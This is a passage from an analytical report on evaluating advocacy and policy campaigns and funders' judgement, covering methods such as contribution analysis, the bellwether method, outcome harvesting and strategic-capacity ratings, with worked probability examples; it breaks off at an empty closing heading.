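A direct test would give several evaluators the same files, keep them apart and compare their answers. Raw agreement would exaggerate how well they did. Suppose two evaluators judge the same 50 contribution claims, and each accepts 40. They give the same verdict on 38 claims, or 76 per cent, which sounds respectable. But two people who each accepted 80 per cent of claims at random would agree 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 per cent of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

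kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is (0.76 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.25 here, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The two evaluators rejected ten claims each, but only four were the same, so a funder would get a different list of claims to distrust from each evaluator.

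The test should also separate collecting evidence from weighing it. If evaluators agree when given the same evidence but disagree when each collects their own, the funder should worry about who chose the interviewees. If they disagree even about the same evidence, clearer rules for weighing it might help.

Evaluators could largely agree and still be wrong. If the institute had chosen which emails they saw, ten honest evaluators could all wrongly conclude that it had secured the clause.

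### Whether the conclusions are true

Checking a conclusion requires comparing it with a better estimate of the same programme's effect. Sheringham and colleagues did something close to this for Year in the Life, a programme in four boroughs of north-east London. It tried to get 189 general practices to follow national guidelines on chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung condition. Its planners gave practices data on their own performance, a template for recording care, and training for doctors and nurses.

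The planners never wrote down a theory of change. After the programme ended, the researchers reconstructed one from about 300 documents and interviews with 14 people, mainly the planners. The early version predicted that sharing data and educating staff would improve care and so reduce emergency hospital admissions. In a later version, the planners recognised that the programme would work only in practices that took an active part.

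The researchers then compared emergency admissions for the disease in the programme's boroughs with those in similar boroughs elsewhere. A ratio above 1 means the programme's boroughs had more admissions, after adjustment for differences such as age and deprivation.

| Period | Admissions relative to similar boroughs | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Before the programme | 1.14 | 0.80 to 1.62 |
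| During the programme | 1.22 | 0.84 to 1.78 |
| After the programme | 1.18 | 0.81 to 1.73 |

If the programme had worked as planned, the ratio should have fallen, but it was slightly higher afterwards than before. The intervals are wide, so the analysis could have missed a modest benefit, but the figures do not support the planners' prediction.

A second analysis compared practices that took an active part with those that took little or no part. The active practices improved more in following the guidelines, but their admissions did not fall either. This helps to distinguish Suchman's two kinds of failure. Many practices had ignored the training, which was a failure of delivery, but the result in the active practices suggests that the theory was also wrong and that better recruitment would probably not have reduced admissions. The researchers raise the possibility that the evidence behind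 the guidelines was flawed.

An evaluator without the admissions figures could easily have written a favourable report. The planners delivered their activities, the active practices changed how they worked, and everyone involved thought that better care would keep people out of hospital. An evaluator who relied on interviews to confirm this last link would have been wrong. One planner called the idea common sense and said that if the expected savings failed to appear, "I would not necessarily conclude that the concept was wrong".

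This case tested the planners' theory rather than a finished theory-based evaluation, since the researchers used the comparison to reach their own conclusion. Like the Ghanaian stove case, it shows that a convincing account can fail at its most important step, but two cases are too few to establish how often this happens.

To estimate an error rate, researchers could hire theory-based evaluators to assess programmes that already have a good randomized trial, without telling them the trial results. Suppose the trials found an effect in 10 of 20 programmes, and the evaluators reported a contribution in 9 of those 10 and in 6 of the other 10. The likelihood ratio of a favourable report would be 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, which would raise a funder's confidence that a programme worked from 30 per cent to only 39 per cent. This estimate would be rough, because with only ten ineffective programmes, the 95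 per cent confidence interval for the 60 per cent false positive rate runs from about 26 to 88 per cent.

The evaluation and the trial would also have to be about the same question. In a case of pre-emption, like the hole in the water bottle, it would be unfair to count the evaluators as wrong unless they had claimed that the result would not have happened without the programme.

Programmes with trials also differ from the cases where funders most need theory-based evaluation, because they have many units, a fixed treatment and a measured outcome. An evaluator who does well on a clinic programme may do worse on a campaign over a bill, where there are fewer records and everyone involved wants credit. An error rate measured on programmes with trials would therefore probably understate the rate for campaigns like the institute's. Funders who have no error rate should give less weight to the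 name of the method and more to evidence they can check, such as a dated draft.

### Interviewers who do not know the programme

Interviewers using the Qualitative Impact Protocol ask people what has changed in their lives and why, without knowing which programme is being evaluated. This reduces bias because respondents are less likely to praise the programme out of politeness, and interviewers cannot steer them towards it.

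A mention of the programme can be much more informative when the interviewer has not prompted it, even though fewer people will offer one. Suppose, using invented figures, that an aide who is asked directly would credit the institute 90 per cent of the time if it had influenced her and 60 per cent of the time if it had not, a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If nobody prompts her, she might mention it 50 per cent of the time in the first case and 10 per cent in the second, a ratio of 5. Silence also becomes weaker evidence against the institute, because half the aides it had influenced would not mention it.

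Blinding would help with the Ghanaian stove users if they were trying to please the interviewer, but not if they believed that the stoves had made them healthier. Blinding is also harder to arrange in a legislature. An aide who hears several questions about accident reporting can guess who is interested, and an interviewer who knows nothing about the bill cannot ask why the definition changed between two drafts.

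Realist evaluators instead tell respondents the theory and ask them to correct it. An evaluator can use both approaches if the blinded interviews come first, because once an aide has heard the institute's account of its victory, nobody can find out what she would have said without it.

### Tests and material kept apart

Evaluators can also register their tests with someone outside the evaluation before they read the files. An honest evaluator could stay disciplined with a private note, but a registered copy lets readers check whether the final report left out any tests. This also addresses Rick Davies's worry that evaluators test some claims and leave them unpublished. Registration doesn't make a weak test strong, though. For example, an institute could register the prediction that its sponsor would thank it, which could easily come true even if the institute's work had no effect.

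When evaluators cannot write useful tests until they have read some of the material, they can set part of it aside, build the theory on the rest, and then check the theory against the part they set aside. This would address the weakness that Malengreaux and colleagues found, because readers could see which parts of a revised theory had survived new evidence.

It is better for evaluators to hold back a whole source than to split the emails at random. A random split will put messages from the same conversation in both halves, so the second half will seem to confirm the first. For example, evaluators could develop the theory from the institute's and the sponsor's files, then write down what the coalition's files should contain if the theory is right before opening them.

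### Language models as coders

Some evaluators now use language models to code interviews. The evaluator gives the model transcripts and instructions, and the model marks each passage in which a speaker claims that one thing led to another. The evaluator can then count the claims or map them, with each claim linked to the passage it came from. This makes it practical to code a hundred interviews instead of twenty, and to recode them all when the instructions change.

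The evaluator still has to check the model's results against a person's coding. Suppose the interviews contain 40 claims about the institute's influence, and the model marks 54 passages, of which 36 are real claims. It has found 90 per cent of the claims, but a third of the passages it marked are not claims. For example, it may have marked "the institute sent its draft and then the sponsor wrote her clause" as a causal claim, when the speaker only gave the order of events.

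An evaluator who reads the marked passages can remove the 18 mistakes but won't find the four missing claims. Those could be the most important ones, such as an opponent's remark that the sponsor had made up her mind before the campaign, so someone also has to read a random sample of whole transcripts.

Running the same model twice can't replace a second coder, because the two runs may agree almost perfectly by repeating the same errors. A more useful check is to swap the names of the institute and the coalition throughout the transcripts and run the coding again. If the institute's claims are coded as stronger under its own name than under the coalition's, something other than the evidence is affecting the codes. This check is much easier with a machine because human coders would remember the first version.

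Faster coding also does nothing about an unbalanced choice of interviewees, such as six people suggested by the institute.

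## How advocacy campaigns are evaluated

Evaluators of advocacy often interview people whom the campaigners suggested, because few others saw the campaign from the inside. They also have to account for opponents who fight back, allies who share or hide the credit, defeats that may lead to later wins, and bad laws that never pass. The British think tank ODI (2017) cites a 2014 review that listed 20 methods and tools for this work.

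### What makes advocacy hard to evaluate

*Measuring and Understanding Education Advocacy* (Whitehurst, Stuit and colleagues, 2015) examines campaigns over school bills in three American states. Groups on the same side often wanted different things from a bill, and opponents exploited their public disagreements. In Tennessee in 2013, the governor proposed giving a limited number of poor pupils vouchers, which are public money for private school fees. He withdrew the bill when others tried to extend them to more pupils. An evaluator who assumed that more campaigning always helps would misread such a case.

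In North Carolina, researchers asked who had shaped a bill on charter schools, which are publicly funded but independently run. Leaders of advocacy groups often named their own group as the main driver, while legislators frequently mentioned several groups. Hopkins (2021), in *Tools and Tips for Implementing Contribution Analysis*, reports from her work at Itad that some decision-makers are reluctant to credit outsiders at all.

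The Tennessee bill returned in 2014 and passed the Senate by 21 votes to 10, but its House sponsor withdrew it because too few committee members supported it. Its supporters could fairly claim some progress, but campaigners can say after almost any defeat that they improved the next bill's chances. To make that claim testable, they need to name a specific gain from the campaign, such as five members who have publicly promised to vote for the next bill. The evaluator can then check how those members vote.

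Evaluators have even less evidence to examine when a campaign tries to prevent a law. Suppose an institute opposes 20 bills and 18 fail. If 85 per cent of similar bills fail without opposition, 17 would have failed anyway, and chance could easily account for the other one. The evaluator would learn more from finding a bill that was close to passing and investigating why its supporters changed their minds.

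### Interim outcomes

To track interim outcomes, evaluators ask the campaigners which changes should come before the final vote, then check records and interview outsiders to see whether those changes happened.

One Tennessee group gave the governor's task force information on private schools' spare places, fees and testing. Whitehurst and colleagues found this information in the task force's report, which the governor drew on when he wrote his bill. The bill failed even though the group had achieved its interim outcomes.

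Interim outcomes are good evidence about the steps a campaign has already completed, but much weaker evidence about the steps that remain. Suppose that 70 per cent of campaigns that eventually won had gained an ally on the relevant committee, but so had 50 per cent of those that lost. The likelihood ratio is 1.4, so learning that a campaign had gained an ally would raise its estimated chance of victory from 30 per cent to only about 38 per cent.

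Campaigners can also choose their interim outcomes after seeing what happened. In 18 months the institute will probably gain an ally, a newspaper article or an invitation to testify, and it could present whichever it got as the planned next step. The evaluator should agree on a list of expected interim outcomes with the institute at the start and report any that didn't happen.

### The bellwether method

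In the bellwether method, evaluators interview influential people who follow many policy issues, without telling them beforehand which issue the evaluation is about. Researchers at the Harvard Family Research Project developed the method to evaluate a Packard Foundation-funded campaign for universal preschool in California. They interviewed politicians, journalists, business leaders, academics, funders and advocates.

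Coffman and Reed advise in *Unique Methods in Advocacy Evaluation* that at least half of the influential people interviewed have no special connection to the issue. The interviewer first asks which three issues top the policy agenda. The interviewer names the policy only later, then asks who supports and opposes it and how likely the government is to adopt it in the next five years. The evaluator learns how prominent the issue is and whether influential people repeat the campaign's arguments.

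An issue can become prominent for reasons unrelated to the campaign. Suppose an evaluator interviews 20 bellwethers in month six of the institute's campaign and 20 in month ten, and the number who mention accident reporting rises from one to nine. The accident in month nine explains the increase at least as well as the institute's work does. If several bellwethers also used the institute's unusual definition of a serious accident, that would be better evidence that its message had spread.

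The topic is also hard to keep secret. According to Harvard Family Research Project's *Evaluating an Issue's Position on the Policy Agenda*, the Californian bellwethers knew the interview would be about education policy for children. Some may therefore already have had schools in mind when they answered the first question, which was about policy in general. Anyone interviewed a second time could guess the topic.

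The evaluators held 40 interviews in 2005 and more than 70 in 2008, when they added 30 local leaders. Interviewing different people can make opinion appear to change when it has not. If 10 of 40 state leaders named preschool in each round, and 15 of the 30 local leaders did so in the second, the overall share would rise from 25 to 36 per cent even though the share among state leaders had stayed the same.

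### Ratings of policymakers and of advocates

Advocates learn a lot about individual politicians that never appears in voting records. The Harvard researchers also designed a way to collect this knowledge, in which at least three to five advocates rate each policymaker. They rate support from 1 (no sign of support) to 4 (a well-known champion), influence from 1 to 4 based on things like seniority and committee posts, and their own confidence in the ratings from 1 to 3. The evaluator combines the ratings and repeats the exercise, perhaps every year, to see whether support is growing.

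The influence scale helps evaluators avoid the common mistake of counting every member's support equally. Suppose the institute wins over two junior members, who each move from 1 to 3 on support, but loses the committee chair, who drops from 4 to 1. Total support rises by one point. If the evaluator multiplies each change by the member's influence, which is 1 for each junior member and 4 for the chair, the total falls by eight points, which better describes the clause's prospects.

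The lowest rating on the support scale, 1, covers both silence and open opposition. If the institute persuaded a hostile chair to stay out of the debate, it might have saved the clause, but his rating would not change. The raters also have an interest in showing progress, and several of them may be repeating the same rumour. An evaluator can test their judgement by comparing earlier ratings with later votes.

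Whitehurst and colleagues asked legislators and political insiders to rate the influence of the advocacy groups. They included an invented group, Road to Educational Achievement, which scored an average of 2.26 on a scale from 1 (no influence) to 7 (major influence). In a survey without an invented group for comparison, a real group with the same score could have told its funders that it had some influence.

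The real groups scored higher than the invented one, but perceived influence also closely followed who had won. In Louisiana and North Carolina, where the bills passed, respondents rated supporters as more influential than opponents. In Tennessee, where the bill failed, they rated opponents as more influential on legislators' support and opposition. The two sides generally gave similar ratings, so this was not simply boasting by the winners. The winners may really have been more influential, or people may have inferred influence from the result. Comparison with the invented group cannot distinguish between these explanations, because that group was not on the winning side. Only 30 to 37 per cent of those surveyed replied, and the rate among legislators was never above 23 per cent.

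### Debriefs after intense periods

In the spring of 2006, evaluators from Innovation Network were studying a coalition that campaigned for immigration reform. That spring, senators reached a compromise on reform and hundreds of thousands of people demonstrated in American cities. The evaluators found it unthinkable to interview the coalition's leaders during these events, but waiting left gaps in their data, especially about meetings with policymakers.

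Evaluators developed the intense-period debrief to study bursts of campaign activity. Soon after a burst ends, the evaluator asks campaigners, individually or in a group, what set it off, who decided how to respond, what worked and what they would do differently. The answers can include details of private meetings that people would forget within months.

Everyone in a debrief is usually on the same side, and a group discussion can turn several memories into one agreed story. In the case of the clause, the evaluator should interview staff separately in the week after the accident, before they know whether the bill will pass, and bring them together afterwards. Staff may remember that the sponsor's office called them first, which would complicate a later account of how the institute persuaded the sponsor.

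### Outcome harvesting

Outcome harvesting, which Ricardo Wilson-Grau developed with colleagues, suits campaigns whose plans change too often for a fixed list of goals. An evaluator identifies changes that have already happened and works back to what the campaign did. The first descriptions of these changes come from staff and documents. Each description should state who changed what, when and where, and how the campaign contributed. The evaluator then asks people outside the campaign who know about the change whether the description is accurate.

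An outsider may confirm much less than the report suggests. For example, a committee clerk can confirm that the chair scheduled a vote in month eleven, but may not know why. The evaluator should therefore ask separately whether the change happened and what caused it, and ask about the cause before showing the clerk the institute's explanation.

If the institute picks both the entries to check and the people who check them, unanimous agreement is weak evidence that the entries are true. Choosing the entries at random is much better. If nine of 40 entries were false, a random check of ten would miss all nine only about 5 per cent of the time. Even if all 40 are true, they record only what changed, so the evaluator has to ask separately about the legislators whose positions did not change.

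### Contribution analysis applied to campaigns

Evaluators have also used Mayne's contribution analysis on whole campaigns. *Contribution Analysis in Policy Work* (Kane, Levine and colleagues, 2017) presents five cases from American state and national policy. In *Using Contribution Analysis to Explore Potential Causal Linkages*, the same four evaluators describe drawing timelines of meetings, publications and media work and comparing them with when a policy moved. They tested other explanations by reading documents and interviewing allies, other groups trying to influence the policy, and policymakers.

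Kane and Levine worked on an evaluation of the Modernizing Foreign Assistance Network (MFAN), a coalition that wanted to reform American foreign aid. The Hewlett Foundation commissioned the evaluation, which covered 2008 to 2016. One of the four outcomes they studied was President Obama's 2010 directive on global development. In a talk called *Contribution Analysis in Policy Work*, Kane and Levine (2018) asked separately how far MFAN contributed to the issuing of the directive, to its content, and to the changes that followed.

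The evaluators relied on extensive surveys and interviews. Ingran, San Martin and Veillette (2017) summarise the results in *MFAN Evaluation Finds Focused, Effective Coalition Shaping Foreign Assistance Policy*, on the coalition's own website. The evaluators concluded that MFAN had helped bring reform ideas into the mainstream, fostered support in both parties, and enabled its members to achieve more together than they would have separately. They also found missed opportunities, particularly over congressional rules that limit how flexibly officials can use aid.

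The conclusion about achieving more together is a counterfactual claim. Coalition members may well believe it, but they have never seen what they would have achieved separately. Readers of the summary also learn that the coalition was effective, but not whether the directive would have existed without it.

In another case, Levine and her colleagues could not reach the policymaker, and the people they interviewed contradicted each other. They published their analysis and said they could not make a firm claim about the campaign's contribution. A funder may find that conclusion frustrating, but it is more useful than a confident account based on interviews with whoever was available.

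The charity Sightsavers tried contribution analysis after an ordinary evaluation of its work in four African countries had taught its staff little about advocacy. One major success, a national eye health policy in Sierra Leone, was not among the project's original goals. Sightsavers' *Reflections on contribution analysis* (2026) describes a pilot that used nine interviews to study this policy and eleven to study a revision of Senegal's electoral code. The staff learned new things about how both changes came about, but the work took so long that they do not expect to use the method for every achievement.

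Sightsavers concluded that the method worked, but it had chosen both cases because they were successes. The pilot could therefore show that the method produces interesting accounts of successful campaigns, but not that it can detect a campaign that made no difference. Adding a failed campaign, or a success that nobody at the charity had worked on, would have made the test harder.

Scores can hide the same weakness. *Methodology Guide to Contribution Analysis for Christian Aid* (Talcott, 2016) describes an evaluation of a health governance programme in Kenya. Evaluators scored how fully each outcome had come about and the programme's share in it, both from 1 to 3, and multiplied the two scores. Staff scored the influence of outside factors. Communities' engagement in advocacy got 1.5 × 2 = 3. But because the scale has no zero, an outcome that came about fully without the programme's help would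 also get 3 × 1 = 3. Talcott calls the scores illustrative and advises against the method when the main aim is to show donors a success.

### Itad's experience

Hopkins draws on five evaluations, each lasting 6 to 18 months, of groups of advocacy organisations. Her teams never completed all of Mayne's six steps in order. When she asked an audience at a British evaluation conference in 2019 whether anyone had, nobody raised a hand. Interviewees were not available when the teams needed them, and the teams sometimes developed the theory of change after the first interviews. In Germany, coalition talks after an election kept the evaluators from interviewing a member of parliament, so they had to soften some findings.

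Like Ton and colleagues, she finds that rival explanations often get too little attention. By the time evaluators test them, everyone is tired and drawn to the first version of the story. One of her remedies is to make a different team member responsible for spotting bias at each meeting.

Her first lesson, which resembles the World Bank's advice, is to start with the outcome, ask what might have led to it and what led to those things in turn, and only then ask what the campaigners did. Her other lessons are to accept uncertainty, decide how much evidence is enough, and involve clients early.

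Hopkins suggests sharing early findings so that evaluators can drop leads the client is not interested in. This saves money, but a funder that hopes to hear about its own influence may have little interest in the coalition's. The evaluator should let the client choose which outcomes to study, but not which rival explanations to drop.

### Copied text, thanks and press coverage

Campaigners who want to show their influence often offer the same three kinds of evidence.

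| Evidence | A claim it supports | A claim it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| Text copied into a bill | The drafters used the campaign's text, if they had no other source for it | The bill would have failed, or lacked such a provision, without the text |
| A legislator's thanks | The campaigners had contact with the legislator's office | The legislator changed her mind or her vote |
| Press mentions | Journalists noticed the campaign | Legislators read the coverage and acted on it |

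Copied text is the strongest of these, but it is much better evidence of use than of need, as the earlier calculation for the clause showed. It can also remain in a bill that has lost its main purpose. The North Carolina bill originally created an independent board to oversee charter schools, but the final law had only an advisory one. A group that counted how many of its sentences survived could have reported a success even though it had lost the provision it cared about most.

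A legislator's thanks, such as the sponsor's warm letter, may be only politeness. On Coffman and Reed's confidence scale, raters give the lowest score to information such as a politician saying they "love the issue" in a small meeting where they feel pressure to be positive. Thanks are stronger evidence when they include a claim the evaluator can check. For example, if the sponsor writes that the institute's figures persuaded the chair to hold a vote, the evaluator can ask the chair whether that is true.

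Press mentions tend to rise with interest in the subject. Suppose newspapers mention the institute in 5 of 10 articles on workplace accidents in month eight and in 30 of 60 in month ten. The institute could report six times as much coverage, but it still appears in half of the articles, and the accident probably caused the increase.

Counts of messages to legislators have a similar problem. One Tennessee legislator told Whitehurst and colleagues that ten to twenty contacts from his own district would be a "tidal wave". Another met a supporter a campaign had brought to his office, decided the supporter did not understand the bill, and continued to oppose it.

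### Informants with something to gain or lose

Allies have reason to praise the institute if they want to work with it again, but less so if they compete with it for grants. A politician may prefer to look independent. Levine describes one who said he knew nothing about a children's march that had tried to influence him. She thought it was not in his interest to say it had influenced him, so she and her colleagues compared his answer with other sources.

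A politician's denial that a march influenced him should change an evaluator's mind only a little. Suppose he would deny it 70 per cent of the time if the march had influenced him and 90 per cent of the time if it had not. The likelihood ratio is about 0.8, so his denial lowers a 30 per cent chance that the march influenced him to 25 per cent. An admission would be more informative, because he has less reason to make one. Praise from a campaign's opponent can also be good evidence, unless the opponent wants to portray a new law as the work of outside lobbyists.

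An evaluation can damage a campaign. If the institute publicly claims the clause's definition as its own, the sponsor may look like the institute's mouthpiece and refuse its next draft, and the operators may use the claim to attack the law. Patton (2008) evaluated a campaign that succeeded partly because its organisers kept it quiet. The organisers had strong reservations about publishing his report because it might alert opponents to their strategy and funding.

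Kane and Levine tell evaluators to consider whether interviewing policymakers could harm the advocacy. On a very sensitive subject, Levine might not approach the main decision-makers, and would keep the findings private. This is a reasonable way to protect people, but it prevents outsiders from checking the conclusion. As a result, published evaluations probably also include too few quiet campaigns.

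An evaluator can reduce the harm by writing a full report for a few readers and a shorter one for the public. If the full report includes the sponsor's draft from month seven, the public version can omit her name and the draft, but it should not credit the institute with a deadline she had already written.

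## Judging advocates by their strategic skill

Even after a careful evaluation of the clause campaign, funders would still have to decide whether to pay for the institute's next campaign, on a different bill with different opponents. In *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy* (Stanford Social Innovation Review, 2011), Steven Teles, a political scientist, and Mark Schmitt, who had worked for a senator and a foundation, argued that funders should worry less about judging campaigns and more about judging the organisations that run them.

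### The argument

1. Luck has a large influence on which campaigns win.
2. Many groups contribute to a victory, so an evaluator can rarely credit one of them.
3. Tactics that worked once tend to stop working, because opponents learn to counter them.
4. Groups therefore need to read events well and adapt to them.
5. Funders should judge this ability, over many years and across all their grants.

Teles and Schmitt illustrate the role of luck with two American campaigns. Supporters of health care reform and of limits on carbon emissions both spent years building coalitions and working with business. Congress passed the health law in 2010, but the climate bill never reached the Senate floor. Teles and Schmitt think the difference may have been mainly luck, though two campaigns are too few to show it. Peter Levine's *how to evaluate advocacy* cites research by Jeffrey Berry and four colleagues,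 who found that money explains only about 5 per cent of the variation in lobbying outcomes. Luck could explain much of the rest, but so could skill and the advantage of defending the status quo.

Academics who studied medical costs and activists who organised for progressive candidates also contributed to the health law. This makes any one group's share hard to identify, for the same reasons as in the clause example.

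Teles and Schmitt point out that flooding Congress with phone calls worked until everyone did it. Lawsuits by public interest groups became somewhat less effective after the 1970s, when their targets formed their own organisations. So even if an evaluator proves that a briefing won the clause, the institute may not win the next one the same way.

Teles and Schmitt want funders to look at "strategic capacity", an organisation's ability to think and act collectively and to adapt to opportunities and setbacks. They prefer it to a logic model, which only describes what staff will do if events go as expected.

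They recommend a long assessment period because a victory may not last. The celebrated tax reform that Congress passed in 1986 later unravelled bit by bit, whereas airline deregulation survived strong early opposition. An evaluator of the institute should therefore ask how it plans to defend the clause when operators lobby for a narrower definition of "serious".

This argument has a gap, because if luck and allies make it hard to tell what effect a campaign had, they also make it hard to tell how skilled its organizers were. A funder needs either signs of skill that do not depend on winning, or enough results for luck to average out.

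### Signs of skill

An evaluator could look for four signs of strategic skill in the institute's work. Teles and Schmitt discuss reputation, networks and adaptation directly. Teles has since suggested that advocates could learn from the reviews armies write after an action.

| What to examine | What would suggest skill | What could mislead the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation | A lobbyist for the operators describes a move by the institute that forced him to change his plans | Friends praise the institute, and rivals for the same grants run it down |
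| Changes of course | Staff stopped sending briefings when they learned that nobody read them | Staff may change tactics often because they have no plan |
| Explanations of defeats | Staff identify a mistake of their own and avoid it in the next campaign | A good writer can make any defeat sound instructive |
| Place in the network | Committee aides and other groups ask the institute for advice | People may know the institute only because it hosts many events |

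Suppose the institute lost a second clause, on fines. "We ignored small operators in the chair's district, and they turned him against us" is a much better explanation than "The political climate was against us", which would fit any defeat. The evaluator can ask the chair whether the first explanation is true, then check whether staff met such operators before the next bill.

Teles and Schmitt warn that advocates may admit their difficulties only to people they trust, so a consultant on a short contract will probably hear a flattering account. They want foundation staff to follow the politics closely for years and work like intelligence analysts, who compare unreliable sources and can learn even from lies. They praise conservative foundations whose staff read what their grantees wrote instead of asking for special reports.

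A good evaluator would also notice what an organisation does for others. Teles and Schmitt describe groups that train young writers and activists and then lose them to more prominent organisations. High staff turnover can look like bad management even when it benefits the wider movement.

They value reputation most as a sign of strategic skill, but one of their own examples shows that it can mislead. MoveOn, an American group founded in 1998, asked members for many small actions instead of organising them in the usual way. Other people in politics doubted it for years before it became one of the country's most effective advocacy groups. A funder relying on its reputation in the early years would probably have turned it down.

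### How long a record has to be

Suppose each grant has a one in ten chance of success and the results are independent. The probability that five grants in a row all fail is 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59, so this is more likely than not even if the funder chose well. The probability that every grant fails drops below 5 per cent only once there are 29 grants.

Such a run is also weak evidence about whether one funder is better than another. A weaker funder that succeeds one time in twenty has a 0.95⁵ = 0.77 chance of five straight failures, compared with 0.59 for the better funder. The likelihood ratio is 0.59 / 0.77, or about 0.76. Someone who initially thought a funder equally likely to be either kind would, after five failures, still give it a 43 per cent chance of being the better kind.

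With 50 grants each, the better funder should expect five successes and the weaker one 2.5. Even then, the better funder has an 11 per cent chance of two successes or fewer, and the weaker one has a 10 per cent chance of five or more. An advocacy group that runs one campaign every 18 months would need 75 years to run 50.

Results are often not independent either. If ten grants each have a 10 per cent chance of success and succeed or fail separately, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. If all ten depend entirely on the same party winning an election, the chance is only 10 per cent, and a single unlucky election result makes all ten fail. This supports Teles and Schmitt's advice to practise "spread betting" by funding different strategies, organisations and even issues.

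They also want funders to ask whether their whole portfolio earns alpha, a return above the average. Investors can check this against a market index, but advocacy funders have no such index. If five of 50 campaigns win and three would have won without the grants, the grants added two victories. Funders still need to investigate individual campaigns to learn which wins depended on their grants, though they could save money by concentrating on the few large wins that account for most of the claimed benefit.

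### Hits-based giving

*Hits-based giving* (Karnofsky, 2016) describes a related approach at Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker, which was willing to back work that was more than 90 per cent likely to fail, as long as the expected value was high enough. Expected value is the sum of the values of all possible results, each multiplied by its probability. A grant that is certain to prevent 500 deaths has the same expected value as one with a 10 per cent chance of preventing 5,000.

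Holden Karnofsky, who approved the organisation's grants with Cari Tuna, suspected that a few enormous successes account for much of the good that philanthropy does. One of his examples came from Teles's book about donors who funded the conservative legal movement without being able to predict its success.

Karnofsky, like Teles and Schmitt, accepts frequent failure and wants funders to trust capable people. But Teles and Schmitt want funders to spread their bets because they think funders can't know which strategy will work. Karnofsky puts more faith in the funder's judgement. He wanted well-informed staff to find ideas that few others appreciated, and as few people as possible to make the decision. He also began by comparing causes, whereas Teles and Schmitt take the funder's goals as given.

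A funder that expects nine in ten of its grants to fail can excuse any single failure, so it needs some other way to find out whether it is choosing badly. Wildeford (2016), in *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, offered $1,500 for a study of how often the approach succeeds. Karnofsky had acknowledged that famous successes may mislead because people forget the failures, but said his examples came from a fairly short list of prominent philanthropists. Using a short list reduces the problem but doesn't supply a success rate.

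Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). The current version of the essay, *Hits-Based Giving*, still focuses on expected value but places more demands on grantees. Staff try not to fund a project unless they know what success would look like. They also forecast each grant's chance of success and track the forecasts, which should make it easier to tell bad luck from bad judgement. The essay lists disappointments too, such as advocacy for pandemic preparedness after COVID-19, where most of the proposed funding was never authorised.

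### Whether reputation follows luck

In Whitehurst and colleagues' survey, respondents generally rated the winning side as more influential, so a funder who asks other people how skilled an advocate is may mostly learn whether that advocate has been lucky.

Suppose 20 of 100 groups are skilled and win 30 per cent of their campaigns, while the other 80 win 10 per cent. After one campaign each, six skilled groups and eight ordinary ones will have won, on average. A winner is therefore more likely to be ordinary than skilled. Among groups that win twice in a row, about 69 per cent will be skilled, so a longer record makes skill easier to identify.

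Teles agrees that people read too much into political success. In an interview for Firetail's *A shield not a sword*, he compared advocacy to Russian roulette with 20,000 chambers, in which the advocate's preparation matters only when the loaded chamber comes up. He added that "you can't evaluate this". That seems too pessimistic, since an evaluator can check in any month whether the institute has draft wording ready and knows whom to call.

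Evaluators can also ask about an advocate's reputation before a vote, and ask for opinions of specific decisions instead of general praise. If an opponent says in month eight that the institute has chosen the right committee member to approach, that judgment cannot depend on whether the clause later passes.

### Whether funders choose people like themselves

A funder who relies on trust and long acquaintance to judge advocates may mistake similarity for skill. An advocate who went to the same university as the funder and uses the same jargon can easily sound perceptive. Intelligence analysts have the same problem, because years of contact with a group can turn informants into friends.

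Karnofsky openly acknowledged that he lived with people who shared his interests and did not want to exclude friends from advising him or applying for grants, because he valued their opinions most. He thought avoiding grants involving friends would make the organisation miss some of its best opportunities. His safeguards included disclosing relationships to decision-makers, looking for the best counterarguments, and consulting staff who had no personal connection.

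These safeguards are sensible, but they are internal. Since August 2017 the organisation has not written publicly about personal relationships with its partner organisations, so outsiders are less able to judge whether friendship influenced a grant. A funder could ask someone who opposes the institute's goals to assess its skill, and could also have outsiders rate several groups' accounts of their defeats with the names removed.

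### Checking ratings against results

Teles and Schmitt give no data to show that groups with more strategic capacity win more often. Coefficient Giving says one of its most consistent findings is that past performance predicts future results, but its essay gives no figures either. Some of its favourite examples had little track record. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), a training programme for AI safety researchers was a student-run side project when it received its first grant of $250,000 in 2019. It now trains around 100 people at a time.

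Nathan Huttner, Jason Blau and Ivan Barkhorn of Redstone Strategy Group doubt that experts can judge campaigns well without help. Their Stanford Social Innovation Review article, *Assessing Advocacy*, cites the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who found that experts develop reliable intuition when their environment is regular and they have long practice in it. Chess players have both, but advocates work in unpredictable conditions and may wait years for a result.

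Huttner and colleagues propose scoring nine conditions from 1 to 5, including a capable leader, a feasible solution and powerful supporters inside government. They use the scores to estimate the chances of getting an issue on the agenda, passing a policy and carrying it out, then multiply the three. If the chances for the clause were 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9, the product would be 0.36. If the institute could raise the chance of passage to 0.7, the product would be 0.50, so its expected contribution would be about 14 percentage points.

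The scores are still judgements. In one campaign over oil shale, the estimated chance of success was about one in five without a particular group and one in two with it. Huttner and colleagues illustrate the method with cases like this one but do not show how often such estimates are accurate.

Marc Holley, Matthew Carr and Mindy Hightower King, evaluators at the Walton Family Foundation, also defended formal measures in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, although Teles and Schmitt had named the foundation as a model of their approach. They described reports on teacher quality by the group TNTP. They expected one report to attract press coverage and downloads, and counted its citation by the US education secretary as further evidence of success. These measures show that people noticed the report, but the secretary may have cited it because he already agreed with it. A written plan is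 still useful to someone who cares mainly about adaptation, because they can use it to see what the group changed and when.

Professional evaluators defended their tools in a similar way in comments on the original article. Teles and Schmitt replied that evaluators using one such tool chose from 43 components, so they were using their judgement anyway. That is true, but a written choice, like a written probability in process tracing, is easier to challenge than an unwritten one.

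A funder could test its judgement by rating 40 groups, storing the ratings, and years later comparing the results of the top 20 with those of the bottom 20. If the top half won 30 per cent of campaigns and the bottom half 10 per cent, one campaign per group would produce about six wins against two, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Five campaigns per group would produce about 30 wins against 10, which would be hard to dismiss. The funder should compare groups with similar budgets, since a high rating may bring in money that helps a group win. The groups' own probability forecasts could provide evidence sooner.

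### Skilled campaigners with a mistaken goal

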